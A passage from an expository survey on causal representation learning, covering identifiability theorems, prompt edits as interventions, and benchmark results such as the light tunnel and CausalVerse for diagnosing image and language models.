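Intervening on every factor separately requires many environments. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that intervening on several variables at once can greatly reduce that number. They also assume a linear causal model and linear mixing. Each intervention holds some set of variables constant, and we don't need to know which ones. For any two variables A and B, some intervention must hold A constant but not B, and another must hold B constant but not A.

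Six interventions can meet this condition for 20 variables if each variable is the target of a different set of three. Intervening on one variable at a time would take 20 interventions. The number of interventions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. The theorem also requires two versions of the data, with each variable's noise level changing by a different ratio between them. A tester may find this hard to arrange.

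Most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data. Lee and colleagues also prove guarantees for finite samples. They know of only one earlier paper with error bounds for this kind of problem. Its error shrank in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) relaxes a different assumption, made by an earlier method, that the noise has the same distribution in every environment. This may not hold if, for example, laboratories use different measuring devices. The new algorithm still needs linear mixing and at least as many environments as variables, and at most one variable may have Gaussian noise.

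A tester may also want to know about conditions that none of the environments contains. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, ask when models that agree on every observed condition must also agree on a new one. Their answer depends on the log-ratio

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀),

where c stands for the latent variables, a for a condition and a₀ for a reference condition. Suppose we know that the log-ratio for snow at night is the sum of those for snow and for night, apart from a constant. Data on snow by day and on night without snow, along with the reference condition, can then determine what snow at night looks like. If the combination has an effect of its own, they can't. This result concerns only the images. The target model may still respond to the combination in a way that its responses to snow and night alone don't reveal.

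### The circle, and whether prompts can break it

The interventional theorems assume interventions on the true factors, though nobody needs to know which factor each one changed. But a generator can intervene only on factors it already controls. So a tester who wants to discover unknown factors in order to change them seems to have to change them first.

Edits by prompt might offer a way out. Lee and colleagues mention concept edits and style manipulation as possible interventions on latent variables in vision. An image editor can follow the prompt "at night" before anyone has found a coordinate for darkness. The prompt also doesn't have to describe the change accurately, because the theorems depend only on which factors change. Suppose that reviewers found these effects for three prompts:

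| Prompt | Snow | Light | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in winter" | Changes | Changes | Same |
| "at night" | Same | Changes | Changes |
| "in a wide landscape" | Changes | Same | Changes |

Together, the prompts meet the condition Lee and colleagues set for pairs of variables, even though no single prompt isolates a factor. For example, "in a wide landscape" changes the snow but not the light, and "at night" does the reverse.

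The condition would fail if every prompt that added snow also dimmed the light. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for language models. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, a method that learns from those changes can't recover either one separately, even with more texts of the same kind.

Edited images are unlikely to meet the theorem's other requirements. Their pixels aren't linear in the factors, and the prompt "at night" produces a range of light levels instead of a constant one. The editor may also change the mixing function. If it slightly blurs every image, the originals and the edited images don't come from the same g, and the blur may look like an extra factor that all the prompts affect. Replacing the originals with unedited reconstructions, like those Prabhu and colleagues used as a control, should remove some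 of this difference.

Even if all the requirements held, the recovered factors would describe the generator's images, which may not vary as real scenes do. A generator that always dims the light when it adds snow has a single factor for "snowy and dark", although real snow is often sunlit. A generator might also have separate factors for a lamp's position and the direction of the shadows, although moving a real lamp also moves the shadows. A property that never varies in the generated images can't be recovered. For example, if a generator always draws dark shadows under animals, as the four that Bohacek and colleagues studied tended to do, the darkness of those shadows won't be among the recovered factors.

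Researchers need real images taken under different conditions to recover the factors of the world. They can run experiments, such as dimming a lamp, or use existing differences between hospitals, cameras or sites. Existing environments usually differ in several ways at once. The camera-trap locations, for example, differed in species, background and light. The theorem by Ng and colleagues allows for this, but few testers have images from dozens of suitable environments.

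It is also unclear how much a tester would gain from causal representation learning. Someone who can already change each factor separately can run the target model on the changed images and measure its sensitivity without learning a representation. Causal representation learning would be most useful when changes are easy to make but each one affects an unknown mixture of factors. It could separate the factors, or show that two differently worded prompts change the same ones.

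### Tests with known factors

To check whether a method has recovered the right variables, researchers need data for which they know the true values. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a light tunnel, which is a chamber containing a coloured light source, a camera, and two rotating polarisers that dim the light. They controlled five factors: the levels of red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. A network trained with the true values could reliably predict all five factors from the images, so the images contained enough information to recover them.

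They first tested the method from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* on 10,000 ordinary images and, for each factor, 10,000 images from an intervention on that factor. They scored it with the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each true factor with a different learned coordinate and averages the absolute correlations. The maximum is 1, and the rotated coordinates u and v would score 0.71 in the original ball photographs. The method scored 0.285 on the real images and 0.891 on images from a simulator of the same tunnel. The graph it learned differed from the true one by 7.6 edges on average with real images and by 2 with simulated ones.

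The main difference between the two sets of images is noise. The method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, but with the real images they don't, because the light source flickers and the camera adds errors. Gamella and colleagues suggest that this noise makes it harder for the method to detect the interventions.

The other two methods they tested did about as badly on simulated data, so noise doesn't explain their failures. One looks for factors that different kinds of measurement share. It recovered the colours of the light from the camera and the light sensors, but not the polariser angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though each angle sensor measured its angle almost perfectly. The other, CITRIS, learns from sequences with a record of which factor changed at each step. On average, its learned variables explained only 9% of the variance in their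 matching factors on real data and 12% on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues can't tell how much of this came from broken assumptions and how much from poor training.

They used the original code where possible, consulted the designers of two of the methods and tried many settings. After discussions with Locatello and others, they also corrected a statement about one metric and clarified that different settings of the tunnel do produce different images. Their test covers only the mixing function, because they themselves chose the causal relations among the factors. They also point out that a method that passed could still fail on other real systems.

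*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on more complex simulated scenes. The table gives averages over three of them, which are still images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and refracted light. R² is the share of variation in the true factors that a regression can predict from the whole representation.

| Method | Mean correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
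| Training on the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change (uses differences between environments) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview (aligns views of the same scene) | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity (assumes few causal links) | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods that trained without the true factors recovered most of the information about them but didn't separate them. A classifier might still do well with such a representation, but a tester couldn't use it to change one factor at a time. Contrastive learning and multiview had low correlations, as expected, since both aim only to recover blocks. The results on video were worse, and none of the five methods tested had a mean correlation above about 0.25.

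These scenes did not meet the methods' assumptions. The sufficient-change method needs 2n + 1 environments for n varying factors, but the data had only four. Its mean correlation clearly improved when Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments. The method also depends on correct environment labels. On images of people in different rooms, wrong labels lowered its R² to −6.8, far worse than predicting the average every time.

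Recovery can succeed on simpler images. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a test on 10,000 rendered pictures of a seesaw, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels. Four latent variables recorded details such as whether a ball was present or whether a hidden ball had come into view. The learned graph matched the true one exactly. The researchers then switched on one learned variable at a time to see which pixels it affected. A tester would want to do the same with photographs, which have more factors, most of them not simply on or off.

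### Diagnosing models, and the defenders' replies

Examples of researchers using a learned causal representation to diagnose a model's weaknesses are hard to find. The closest ones concern language models. Chen, Liu and Wang applied their algorithm to the outputs of large language models to look for latent causal features. They defend assuming linear mixing by citing evidence that a language model's last internal layer may represent concepts linearly.

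Joshi and colleagues describe another method, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If its assumptions hold, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. Researchers could then change one concept inside the language model and observe the output. This would show how the model uses its internal representation, but a tester would still have to check whether any text a person might write produces the same internal change.

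Defenders of causal representation learning give several reasons for not dismissing it over its poor test results. Gamella and colleagues argue that the theory is already quite advanced and that researchers need to work more on reliable implementations. They found few methods with public, well-documented code, and results often depended heavily on details such as network design.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, suggest that researchers have paid too little attention to the training task. A method might learn by reconstructing images, predicting hidden parts of them or matching two views, and can combine any of these tasks with a constraint such as sparse causal links. In tests on *CausalVerse*, how much a causal constraint helped depended strongly on the task. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from a poor combination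 of task and constraint rather than from the constraint itself. But the researchers compared combinations using known true factors, so a tester looking for unknown factors can't choose the best combination the same way.

Another reply is that learned variables can be useful without being perfect. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) treats them as measurements and judges them by whether they can replace the true variables in a particular causal calculation without changing the answer. The learned brightness in the model with t and b is accurate enough to sort photographs by brightness, but gives the wrong answer if the tester changes it while holding t fixed. A single score for the whole representation would not show this difference.

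Joshi and colleagues also answer the objection that guarantees are unnecessary if a method works in practice. Success on the examples tested doesn't show when the method will work elsewhere, whereas a theorem specifies the conditions under which its result holds, whatever the size of the model. Testers can use some of these conditions even without learning a representation. For example, they can list the properties that each prompt changes, as in the table of snow, light and distance, and check whether any two always change together.
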